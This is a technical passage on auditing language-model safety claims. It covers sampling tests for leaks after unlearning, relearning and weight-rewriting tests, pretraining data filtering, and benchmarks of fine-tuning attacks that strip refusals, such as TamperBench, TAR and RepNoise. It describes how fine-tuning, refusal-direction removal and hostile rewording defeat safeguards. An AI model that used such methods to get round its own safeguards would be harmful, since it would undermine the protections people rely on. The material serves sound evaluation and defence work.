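The cheapest attack is to ask the same question many times. Benchmarks often use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Most deployed models instead choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. If each answer independently reveals the forbidden information with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers reveals it is

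$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If 2 percent of a model's answers leak, a single answer will probably be harmless, but the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent in ten answers and 87 percent in 100.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed sampling many answers to each question and calculating a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on $p$. They tested this on a published model that was supposed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. Under greedy decoding, the unlearning appeared to have worked, but the upper limit was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

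The auditor can refute the developer's claim only if the lower confidence limit on the leak rate is above the claimed rate. A high upper limit is not enough. Suppose 20 of 1,024 answers leak. The one-sided 95 percent limits on the leak rate are then about 1.3 and 2.8 percent, which correspond to a 73 to 94 percent chance of at least one leak in 100 answers. This result would refute a claim that the rate is at most 1 percent, but not a claim that it is at most 2 percent.

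Scholten and colleagues also give a bound for graded scores, such as the share of the reference answer that a response reproduces. The bound adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$ to the observed share of answers that score above a chosen threshold, where n is the number of answers and α is the permitted error rate. With 1,024 answers and α = 0.05, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. If none of those answers leaks, yes-or-no scoring gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent, but the margin for graded scores is still 3.8 points. An auditor looking for rare leaks should therefore decide in advance what counts as a leak and score each answer yes or no.

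Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned repeated sampling into a score for a whole benchmark. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing answer among $k$, averaged over the questions. With yes-or-no scoring, it is the average probability that at least one of $k$ answers leaks. They sampled $n=200$ answers to each question. If $c$ of them leak, the estimate for that question is

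$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no leak. If 4 of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for $k=100$ is 94 percent. Using the observed rate of 2 percent in the simpler formula would give 87 percent, and this method underestimates leakage on average.

The table shows results for a model with a billion parameters on TOFU's invented authors. Another model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a model to make the forget-set answers less likely than they were in the original model. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are other unlearning methods.

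| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the authors | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors, so its 62.2 percent must come from lucky guesses and errors by the judge. In a separate test on news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model that had not been trained on the article correctly answered 669 in at least one of 64 attempts. A score that rises with $k$ therefore does not by itself show that knowledge remains. The evidence against NPO is that it leaked 12 percentage points more than the retrained model at 128 answers.

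RULE, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, repeatedly samples answers from the model and expands the forget set with those that leak. The resulting model leaks far less than one that never had the data, so it must have learned to avoid the correct answers. This supports a claim that people who can only query the model will not get the information, but it does not show that the information is gone. RULE also uses an automated score to find the leaks it trains against, so an auditor should check the result with a different judge.

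Some questions produced leaks far more often than others. If NPO had leaked 20.6 percent of the time on every question, at least one of 16 answers would have contained a leak for 97.5 percent of questions, but the actual figure was 55.8 percent. An auditor can therefore apply the 2-to-87-percent calculation to a single question, but not to a benchmark average.

Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling restricts the model to the most probable next tokens, whose probabilities together reach $p$. On TOFU, with $p$ set to 0.2, leakage hardly rose with more answers, even at a high temperature. An attacker with the weights can remove this limit, but users of an online service may not be able to. Scholten and colleagues proposed training the model to give less varied answers on the forget set, so that sampling would reveal little more than greedy decoding. Reisizadeh and colleagues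 found that adding this training to NPO did not help, and the model leaked on 76.4 percent of questions within 128 answers.

Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for repeated sampling because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 99 percent chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. With open questions, an attacker who collects 128 answers still has to recognize the correct one.

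Repeated sampling tests only the wording that the auditor chose. When Gupta and colleagues translated their questions into seven other languages, the models they attacked leaked in 2.95 percent of responses, but the rate was more than 70 percent when a second model rewrote the questions to be hostile.

### Relearning against a reference model

An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model. To test for leftover knowledge, the auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model and a reference model that never had the capability, using the same data, optimizer and budget, and records the number of updates each needs to reach a set score. The null hypothesis is that the unlearned model needs at least as many updates as the reference. If the unlearned model reliably needs fewer, the auditor rejects the claim of removal.

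The auditor should measure the score on material that was not in the fine-tuning data. Otherwise the attack could succeed against any model by teaching it the answers. Suppose the capability consists of unrelated facts, such as the birthplaces of invented authors. Fine-tuning on half of the authors gives a model no information about the other half. If the unlearned model then improves on the other half and the reference model does not, the unlearned model must have kept some of those facts.

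Both models need several runs. If all five runs of the unlearned model reach the score before any of the reference model's five, a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 1/252, or 0.4 percent. With only three runs per model, the p-value cannot fall below 5 percent. A run that never reaches the score within the budget can rank last.

If the two models relearn equally fast, the test has found no trace of the removed capability, but both may still learn it cheaply.

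Ghosal and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on models they designed for unlearning. Some neurons in these models are shared, meaning they are active for every document. The rest form a pool, and each source of data activates its own fixed, randomly chosen subset of the pool. Facts found in only one source tend to end up in that source's subset, because training on other sources disturbs them less there. Once the subset has learned a fact, training does little to store it in the shared neurons too. The developer unlearns a source by switching off its subset.

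Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, then switched off the part of the model for the books. They compared it with a model of the same size trained only on the web text. They fine-tuned both on part of the books and measured how well each predicted other passages. The two relearning curves matched closely. When they instead used NPO to unlearn the books from a standard model, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within 10 updates.

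The result for NPO is strong evidence against removal. The matching curves support removal in the new models, although certifying it would require an equivalence test. The experiments also switched the books' neurons off without erasing them, so anyone who downloaded such a model could switch them on again. Ghosal and colleagues suggest permanently setting the corresponding weights to zero, and a developer who plans to publish the weights should repeat the relearning test on the zeroed version.

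The method also requires developers to decide before training what counts as a source. The Harry Potter books are easy to label, but a capability such as virology draws on thousands of documents, many of them mainly about something else.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Filtering the training data is meant to prevent a model from ever acquiring the capability. *Deep Ignorance* trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered text. The training data for the most heavily filtered model excluded every document containing two or more of 6,178 terms associated with dangerous biology, which removed 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Another model had a lighter filter in the last stage of training, where a classifier checked the suspect documents and kept those it judged harmless.

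The team measured the models' knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which has 1,273 four-option questions on material that is related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Many of the answers are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other language models all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 percent and the heavily filtered one 34.7 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. The filtering had little effect on general knowledge.

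The main attack fine-tuned each model on 24,453 scientific documents about the filtered topics. It ran for about 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens, which took roughly 17 hours on two graphics processors. The team repeated it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only a small set of added weights. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal activations on a forbidden topic.

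The filtered models resisted attack best in every test except one, which altered the models' activations and used multiple-choice questions. The team reports that they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. When the team included a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model blocked this, but no combination of defences worked when a model was fine-tuned and then questioned with the abstract in its prompt.

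The team's own conclusions are more cautious than the University of Oxford's claim, in its announcement, that a model had "no basis" for acquiring dangerous capabilities. They say 10,000 updates is not very many, and an attacker who can run 100 could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data may be harder to get, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also expect that other attacks could recover more than theirs did.

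### The same outputs from different weights

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that slow relearning is poor evidence that information is missing. A model with one parameter, $a$, shows why. The input $x$ is either 1 or −1, the correct output is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $ax$. If the developer releases it with $a=0$, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The loss is

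$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2 ,$$

and its slope at $a=0$ is −1. One update with a learning rate of 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and the model is now always right. It contained no information about the answers, but it took a single update to learn them.

Now suppose the developer writes $a$ as $s\times b$, where $s$ is a fixed number and training changes only $b$. At $b=0$, the model's outputs are the same as before. With a learning rate of $\eta$, each update multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta s^2$. If $s=0.1$ and $\eta=1$, the error shrinks by only 1 percent per update, and reducing it by 90 percent takes 230 updates. The model looks much more resistant, but an attacker who raises the learning rate to 100 again needs only one update.

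Rosati and colleagues built a version of this example on a small language model. The released outputs were identical at every scale, but learning a news-sorting task at a fixed learning rate took anywhere from one update to more than 500.

They then rewrote the weights of two *Deep Ignorance* models in ways that left the outputs unchanged. They fine-tuned each version on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the median number of updates to reach 60 percent accuracy on the training questions, and the average accuracy after 293 updates. Each row summarizes three runs of the same attack with different random seeds.

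| Model | Median updates to 60% | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

As released, the unfiltered model relearned faster than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues then rewrote the unfiltered model's weights without removing any knowledge. After that, it took at least 225 updates to relearn in each of three runs, while the released filtered model never took more than 175. Relearning speed in this attack therefore depended on how the model's weights were written as well as on its training data.

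The experiment is weaker evidence that filtering makes no difference. Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered model and slowed down only the unfiltered one. By their own argument, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can reach, so the fair comparison is between the fastest versions of both models. The sped-up filtered model still scored 6 points lower on the held-out questions than the unfiltered model as released. With standard deviations of 5.0 and 2.2 points over three runs, that gap could be real or due to chance.

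The training data also differed. *Deep Ignorance* used scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues used questions from the benchmark, including ones that are easy to guess, so their attack could have taught the models patterns in the answers as well as biology. The released filtered model scored 45.3 percent on held-out questions, no better than the 46 percent from choosing the longest answer. *Deep Ignorance* found that training on other multiple-choice questions raised scores by only about 2 points, but that training would not teach patterns specific to WMDP. The mathematical analysis in the reply is also exact only for plain gradient descent, and other optimizers need their own analysis.

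*Deep Ignorance* gives good evidence that filtered models withstand a long attack with scientific text better than models with safeguards added later. The reply shows that an auditor cannot treat the number of updates an attack needs as a measure of missing information, or assume that another attack would need as many. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance to tampering, but four versions and one attack cannot show that. Elsewhere they describe their result as a limit on certification, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". A test that let the attacker choose the fastest version of each model, used scientific text, and left out guessable questions would come closer to settling the dispute.

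Rewritten weights can also mislead an auditor who is testing unlearning. In the news-sorting experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained a small model on the task and then applied an unlearning method. The unlearned models took an average of 252 updates to relearn the task, while the pretrained model, which had not been trained on it, took 75. This looked like thorough removal, but after they rewrote the weights of one unlearned model, its recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25. The drop shows that the earlier slowness offered little protection, but it does not prove that the unlearned model had kept the skill, because they did not rewrite the reference model.

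Unlearning could also make a model learn everything faster, and the auditor would then wrongly reject the claim of removal. To check for this, the auditor can fine-tune both models on an unrelated subject that is new to them. If the unlearned model learns that faster too, its speed is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

### Residual knowledge inside the model

An auditor with the weights can also look for leftover information without attacking the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, do this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe reads the original model and another reads the unlearned model. Both predict whether a given example was in the forget set, and the training procedure pushes them to make the same predictions. Residual knowledge is the information that both models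 still share about the answer:

$$\text{residual knowledge}=H(Y)-L .$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty, before seeing the activations, about whether an example was in the forget set. $L$ is the probes' average cross-entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains. If half of the examples are in the forget set, the result is 1 bit for perfect predictions and 0 bits for guessing.

On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Goel and colleagues found 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, and 0.08 after RMU, which redirects the model's activations on the forget set. Models retrained without the forget set had 0.002 to 0.003 bits across three model families. The measure therefore clearly distinguishes unlearned models from models that never had the data, which soft-token attacks failed to do.

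Residual knowledge can also differ between models with the same Forget Quality, TOFU's own score. On a Gemma model, NPO and a simpler variant of it both scored 0.73, but NPO left 0.23 bits of residual knowledge and the variant left 0.13.

Goel and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts attack success by comparing it with the success rates of two attacks on unlearned models of different sizes and families. One attack fine-tuned the model on a few harmless examples, and the other removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing. The table compares how well their measure and a strong membership inference attack predict those success rates.

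| Model family | Fine-tuning: residual knowledge | Fine-tuning: membership inference | Removing refusal: residual knowledge | Removing refusal: membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Qwen | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The paper describes these numbers both as correlations and as regression coefficients. If they are correlations, residual knowledge accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in attack success. An auditor could use residual knowledge to decide which models to attack first, but not to predict how well an attack on a particular model will work.

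A low estimate of residual knowledge is weak evidence of removal. The probes are simple and read only the last hidden layer, so the estimate is a lower bound that a more powerful probe might raise. RMU had the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods that Goel and colleagues tested. But Gupta and colleagues attacked RMU and three other methods with hostile questions, and all four models leaked in most of their responses. The two studies used different models, so their results do not contradict each other, but an auditor who saw only the low estimate could easily have passed a model that leaks.

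The measure also concerns data, because the probes predict whether an example was in the forget set. To audit a capability, the auditor would need probes that predict something else, such as which of several answers to a technical question is correct.

Even a perfect measure of the information a model contains would not determine how fast it relearns. The one-parameter model contains no information about the correct answers, yet an attacker needs only one update to restore them. Rosati and colleagues also describe a case in which the information survives but hardly helps the attacker. A model with one parameter trains once on a label of 1 or −1, then many times on examples labelled 0. The parameter shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign, so anyone who inspects it can still read off the original label. But the model's outputs, and the time fine-tuning takes to restore the label, are almost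 the same as if the model had never seen it.

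## Testing the claim that refusals survive fine-tuning

A claim that a model's refusals survive fine-tuning may be about customers, who train the model on harmless data and do not want it to become less safe, or about attackers, who train it to stop refusing. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call the first an average-case safety problem and the second a worst-case security problem. An auditor tests a claim about customers by sampling the kinds of fine-tuned model they would make, and a claim about attackers by looking for the most harmful model that anyone could make within a stated budget.

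### The behavioural shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a model before and after fine-tuning using only its answers. Both versions answer the same randomly drawn prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as its toxicity. The null hypothesis is that fine-tuning has changed the distribution of scores by no more than a tolerance ε (which has nothing to do with the privacy parameter):

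$$\mathcal{D}(P_{\text{before}},P_{\text{after}})\le\varepsilon .$$

The distance $\mathcal{D}$ is the largest difference in the average of φ between the two versions, over all small neural networks φ that convert a score into a number between −½ and ½.

The test is an e-process, so the auditor can stop at any time. If the original model's answer scores $b$ and the fine-tuned model's answer scores $b'$, the auditor multiplies the winnings by

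$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}} .$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator is at most 1 + ε on average, which is never more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the auditor cannot expect to gain. If the models differ by more than the tolerance, the network learns from earlier prompts which scores have become more common, and the winnings grow. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the winnings reach 20.

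Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during training. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80 percent of the changes even for the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original. The test needed fewer prompts, often only hundreds, for versions that had changed more.

A tolerance of zero is too strict for most purposes, because even new sampling settings change a model's scores. Richter and colleagues therefore set the tolerance to 0.0038, the distance that new settings produced in Llama 3. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of ordinary language tasks. The test detected a change in toxicity for all five in each of 24 repeats, with up to 4,000 prompts each. The most toxic of the five fine-tuned models was more toxic than a version deliberately trained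 to refuse less.

For one model, the test rejected the null hypothesis in 3 of 24 repeats at two tolerances where the null should have been true. The paper gives the probability of this as at most 8.6 percent, but that is the probability of exactly three rejections. The probability of three or more is 11.6 percent, so the result is consistent with the guaranteed error rate.

Richter and colleagues tested toxicity and translation, not refusals. Their test also rejects a model that has become safer, because it detects changes in either direction. To test refusals, an auditor could score each answer as compliance or refusal and bet only that compliance with harmful requests has risen. Suppose the developer allows a rise of 5 percentage points, and the auditor stakes half of the winnings on each prompt. Each prompt multiplies the winnings by 1.5/1.025 if only the fine-tuned model complies, 0.5/1.025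 if only the original complies, and 1/1.025 if both comply or both refuse. If compliance has risen by exactly 5 points, the auditor breaks even on average. If it has risen by 22 points, and the fine-tuned model still complies with every request the original complied with, the winnings reach 20 after roughly 50 prompts. A rise of 10 points takes about 200 prompts.

The test compares overall score distributions, so it can miss important changes. If a fine-tuned model starts answering 20 requests about weapons and starts refusing 20 milder ones that it used to answer, the distribution stays the same. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only in response to a rare trigger.

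*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a permutation test with a fixed sample size. The auditor samples many answers to one prompt from both the original and the fine-tuned model, measures how similar they are in meaning, and checks whether the answers differ more between the models than chance would explain. The test can show that the model now answers that prompt differently. But fine-tuning nearly always changes something, so rejecting the null hypothesis of no change does not show that refusals have weakened.

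### How much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

The largest recent experiment tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report it in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made most of the versions with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, using only 1,600 harmless examples per run. They sent every model the same 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models, the compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points higher than before fine-tuning.

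How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended strongly on the data. Three of the datasets teach a model to follow general instructions. One of these, Alpaca, raised compliance with harmful requests in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, by a median of 22 percentage points. The other two datasets, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions, mostly left refusals intact. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7 percent of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34 to 59 percent after LoRA on instruction data, and at most 1.4 percent after LoRA on mathematics or medicine. But the mathematics problems raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

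Changing only the random seed also changed compliance. Three runs with the same model and data differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Every model answered the same requests with greedy decoding, so these differences came from training. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, some seeds raised compliance by at least 10 points and others did not.

Other studies disagree about which data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA on GSM8K in the same Llama-3.1-8B model that Cao and colleagues found almost unaffected. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca did almost no harm to that model's safety. Its answers to one set of harmful requests averaged 1.13 after fine-tuning, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). These studies used different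 versions of the data and different measures of harm, and none isolates the cause of the disagreement. A developer who claims that refusals survive "ordinary fine-tuning" should therefore name the data, the training settings and the measure of harm.

Checking customers' data for harmful content is not enough to protect refusals. Wang and colleagues also rewrote harmless instructions in a way that greatly increased their effect on refusals. A content filter flagged none of the resulting examples, but after training on them, three models averaged 2.08 to 2.82 on the same scale. Openly harmful data produced averages of 4.59 to 4.74.

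A fine-tuned model can still recognize harmful requests internally after it stops refusing them, so an auditor who checks only for recognition can miss the loss of refusals. Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of the harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise finds that fine-tuning suppresses refusals but preserves the detection of harmful content. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that the damage occurs in a mechanism on the output side of the model.

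The probe was more informative when applied just before the model begins its answer. At that position, it separated the two kinds of request less clearly in models whose compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87). An auditor could use this measurement to decide which fine-tuned models to test first.

To audit a claim about customers in general, the auditor needs a sample of fine-tuning runs. Suppose the claim is that at most 10 percent of customers' runs will raise compliance by more than 5 points. If the auditor draws runs at random from a stated mix of datasets and settings and measures compliance accurately, 29 runs without such a rise would certify the claim with 95 percent confidence. The 138 models of Cao and colleagues are not such a sample, because the researchers chose the datasets and used each one repeatedly.

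### Claims of tamper resistance that failed outside tests

Several research groups have tried to make refusals, or the removal of a capability, withstand deliberate tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a training method that repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack achieves little. According to Qi and colleagues, the paper previously claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Its current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

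Another defence, RepNoise, trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. Its developers reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise evaluation with the same model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training data and ran each attack five times with different seeds. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as a model with no defence. The RepNoise developers' reported results fell within the range of the five runs, so they had not misreported anything. But they had kept the training data in a fixed order, so repeating the attack would have given the same result every time.

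If an attack succeeds with one seed in five, a single run will miss it 80 percent of the time. An auditor needs 14 runs for a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem when they reran three of TAR's original attacks. They tested whether TAR keeps a model from relearning hazardous biology, rather than whether it preserves refusals, because its reported benefit for refusals was only marginal. Results for the two defences could also change drastically with a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly different settings, or a small change to the format of the test prompts. The team also found side effects of the defences that had gone unnoticed.

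TAR's evaluation had a further weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues say they added some of their test attacks after finding that those attacks broke earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but once developers have adjusted a defence until it withstands an attack, that attack's failure is weak evidence that the defence will withstand a new one.

Part of the gap between developers' claims and outside tests may arise because one is measured in examples and the other in steps. If each step processes 32 examples, then 10,000 examples take only 313 steps. Neither number is a good measure of cost. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

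Developers can avoid some of these problems by making narrower claims. Qi and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. But attackers can use methods that a narrow claim doesn't cover. Kuo and colleagues attacked models with fine-tuning defences without doing any fine-tuning, and raised attack success rates from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

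### TamperBench

The 21 models in *TamperBench* have up to 8 billion parameters and include five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, in different formats or languages. Two fine-tune it on harmless text. The last alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

For each model and each fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of learning rate, number of steps and other settings, producing 6,720 tampered models in all. The ninth attack takes seven to eight times as much computation, so the researchers ran it with one fixed configuration. They scored the tampered models with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a judge that rates each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. They discarded any tampered model that lost more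 than 10 percent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and reported the most harmful of the rest.

At least one attack on each of the 21 models produced an average harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Smaller searches on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so the larger models were no more resistant to attack.

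The judge rates the quality of answers as well as whether the model complied, so an average score of 0.74 does not mean that the model complied with 74 percent of requests. Because no answer can score more than 1, at least 74 percent of the answers scored above zero. Small models sometimes scored lower only because their answers were worse. For example, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often.

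Some of the models rarely refused even before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 at that stage, so an auditor should measure the untampered model before testing whether its refusals survive.

The two harmless-data attacks also raised harmfulness. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct they averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the danger from a typical customer, because the search chose the settings that did the most harm.

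The researchers themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and data that was 2 percent harmful. A defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it to resist this attack. A developer could therefore have evidence that refusals survive a small amount of harmful data in a customer's dataset, but no evidence that they survive attackers who have the weights.

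TamperBench concentrates on defences that work through refusals, so its results do not settle how well pretraining filtering holds up.

### The cap on lost ability

Without a cap on lost ability, the search would favor attacks that wreck the model. When the researchers looked only for the highest harmfulness score, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 percent. Random guessing among the ten options would score about 10 percent. A model this damaged may be of little use to an attacker even if it complies with every request.

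The main result does not depend on the exact cap. Loosening the cap lets more tampered models into the comparison, so the worst score can only stay the same or rise. With a 20 percent cap, the worst score rose noticeably for two small Qwen models. A stricter cap could lower the scores. A developer could fairly ask for one if the claim concerned attackers who need a fully capable model.

The details of the cap matter more for individual comparisons, because it is relative to each model's own score before the attack. Qwen3-8B could lose 5.9 percentage points, or about 33 of the 560 test questions. The published TAR model's defence had already reduced its score to 18 percent, so it could lose only about ten questions. An attack within the cap could still produce a model that scored less than half as well as undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored about 45 percent.

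General ability is also an imperfect guide to dangerous ability. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10 percent, scores for conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions usually did too. Scores on a test of biology research skills showed no such relationship. If the claim concerns help with biological weapons, the auditor should use a biology test to set the cap.

*TamperTest*, another framework, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. These measurements would show an auditor whether refusals disappear long before the model loses general ability.

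### TamperBench as a formal audit

TamperBench reports the worst score it found, with no stated null hypothesis or confidence limit. Turning it into an audit requires a claim. Let $r(a)$ be the share of harmful requests that a model complies with after attack $a$, let $u(a)$ be its general ability after the attack, and let $u_0$ be its ability before. A developer might claim that

$$r(a)\le 0.10\quad\text{for every attack } a \text{ in the family with } u(a)\ge 0.9\,u_0 .$$

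The family could be TamperBench's eight fine-tuning attacks, with stated data, a stated range for each setting, and any random seed. The audit has five steps.

1. The auditor divides the harmful requests into search prompts and test prompts, and keeps prompts from the same template together. The auditor divides the ability questions in the same way.
2. The auditor tries 40 settings for each of the eight attacks, using only the search prompts and search questions, and picks the most compliant of the 320 tampered models that stays within the cap.
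3. The auditor sends the test prompts to this model and calculates a lower confidence limit on its rate of compliance.
4. The auditor checks the cap again with the test questions.
5. The auditor repeats the chosen attack with new seeds to learn how reliably it works.

TamperBench, by contrast, used the same harmfulness score to choose each attack and to report its result.

Suppose the chosen model complies with 45 of 200 test prompts, or 22.5 percent. The one-sided 95 percent lower limit is 17.7 percent, well above the claimed maximum of 10 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, fewer than one audit in a million would find 45 or more compliant answers.

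With separate test prompts, 28 compliant answers would have been enough to reject the claim. If the auditor had tried all 320 models on the same 200 prompts and corrected for the search by dividing the error rate by 320, the auditor would have needed 38 to reject it. The 45 compliant answers are enough either way, but 30 would have been enough only with separate prompts.

The lower limit also stays above 10 percent after the earlier correction for an imperfect judge, as long as the judge wrongly flags fewer than about 8.5 percent of harmless answers. If the 200 prompts were similar enough to carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the lower limit would still be roughly 13 percent.

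The developer could reply that the attack damaged the model too much to count. Suppose the model scored 59 percent on ability before the attack, so the cap allows a loss of 5.9 points, and the versions before and after the attack disagree on 20 percent of 560 test questions. The measured loss then has a standard error of about 1.9 points. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true loss is within the cap, the auditor must observe a loss of less than about 2.8 points. The auditor can reject the claim only if both tests pass, so each can be run at the 5 percent level without a correction.

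### Which conclusions need more runs

The developer's claim in this example covers every seed, so the auditor can refute it with one tampered model from a single training run. An attacker who gets a lucky seed can keep the resulting model and share it.

A claim about the attack's average effect needs more runs. Suppose the auditor repeats the attack with four new seeds, and the five models comply with 45, 8, 36, 62 and 18 of the 200 prompts. The average rate is 16.9 percent. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent trials would give a lower limit of about 15 percent, but they come from only five training runs. A t-test on the five rates gives a lower limit of 6.7 percent, so the auditor cannot rule out an average of 10 percent or less.

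TamperBench's published harmfulness scores are biased upwards, because each is the highest score from up to 40 settings. If each measured score had a standard error of 0.025 from the choice of prompts, and all 40 settings were equally effective, the highest score would exceed the true one by about 0.05 on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the settings are not equally effective and every tampered model answers the same requests. Subtracting 0.05 from a score of 0.74 leaves 0.69, which is still very harmful, so the finding that every model can be tampered with stands.

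Smaller differences could come from the search or the seeds. Averaged over the 21 models, the most effective kind of attack scored 0.84, full fine-tuning on harmful data 0.82, and LoRA on harmful data 0.81. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and its base version, which has had no refusal training, averaged 0.84. The base version also scored higher in the other three sizes of Qwen3, but it scored lower in the Llama models. To rank attacks or models, an auditor would have to repeat the whole search several times for each one.

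Whether TAR helps at all depends partly on the judge. With the main judge, the published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 below that of the undefended model. A second judge, trained to imitate the first, gave average scores across the malicious attacks of 0.41 for the TAR model and 0.76 for the undefended model. More training runs would not resolve this difference, so people would have to read a sample of the TAR model's answers and decide which ones an attacker could use.

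## Running, reporting and judging an audit

### Access and cost

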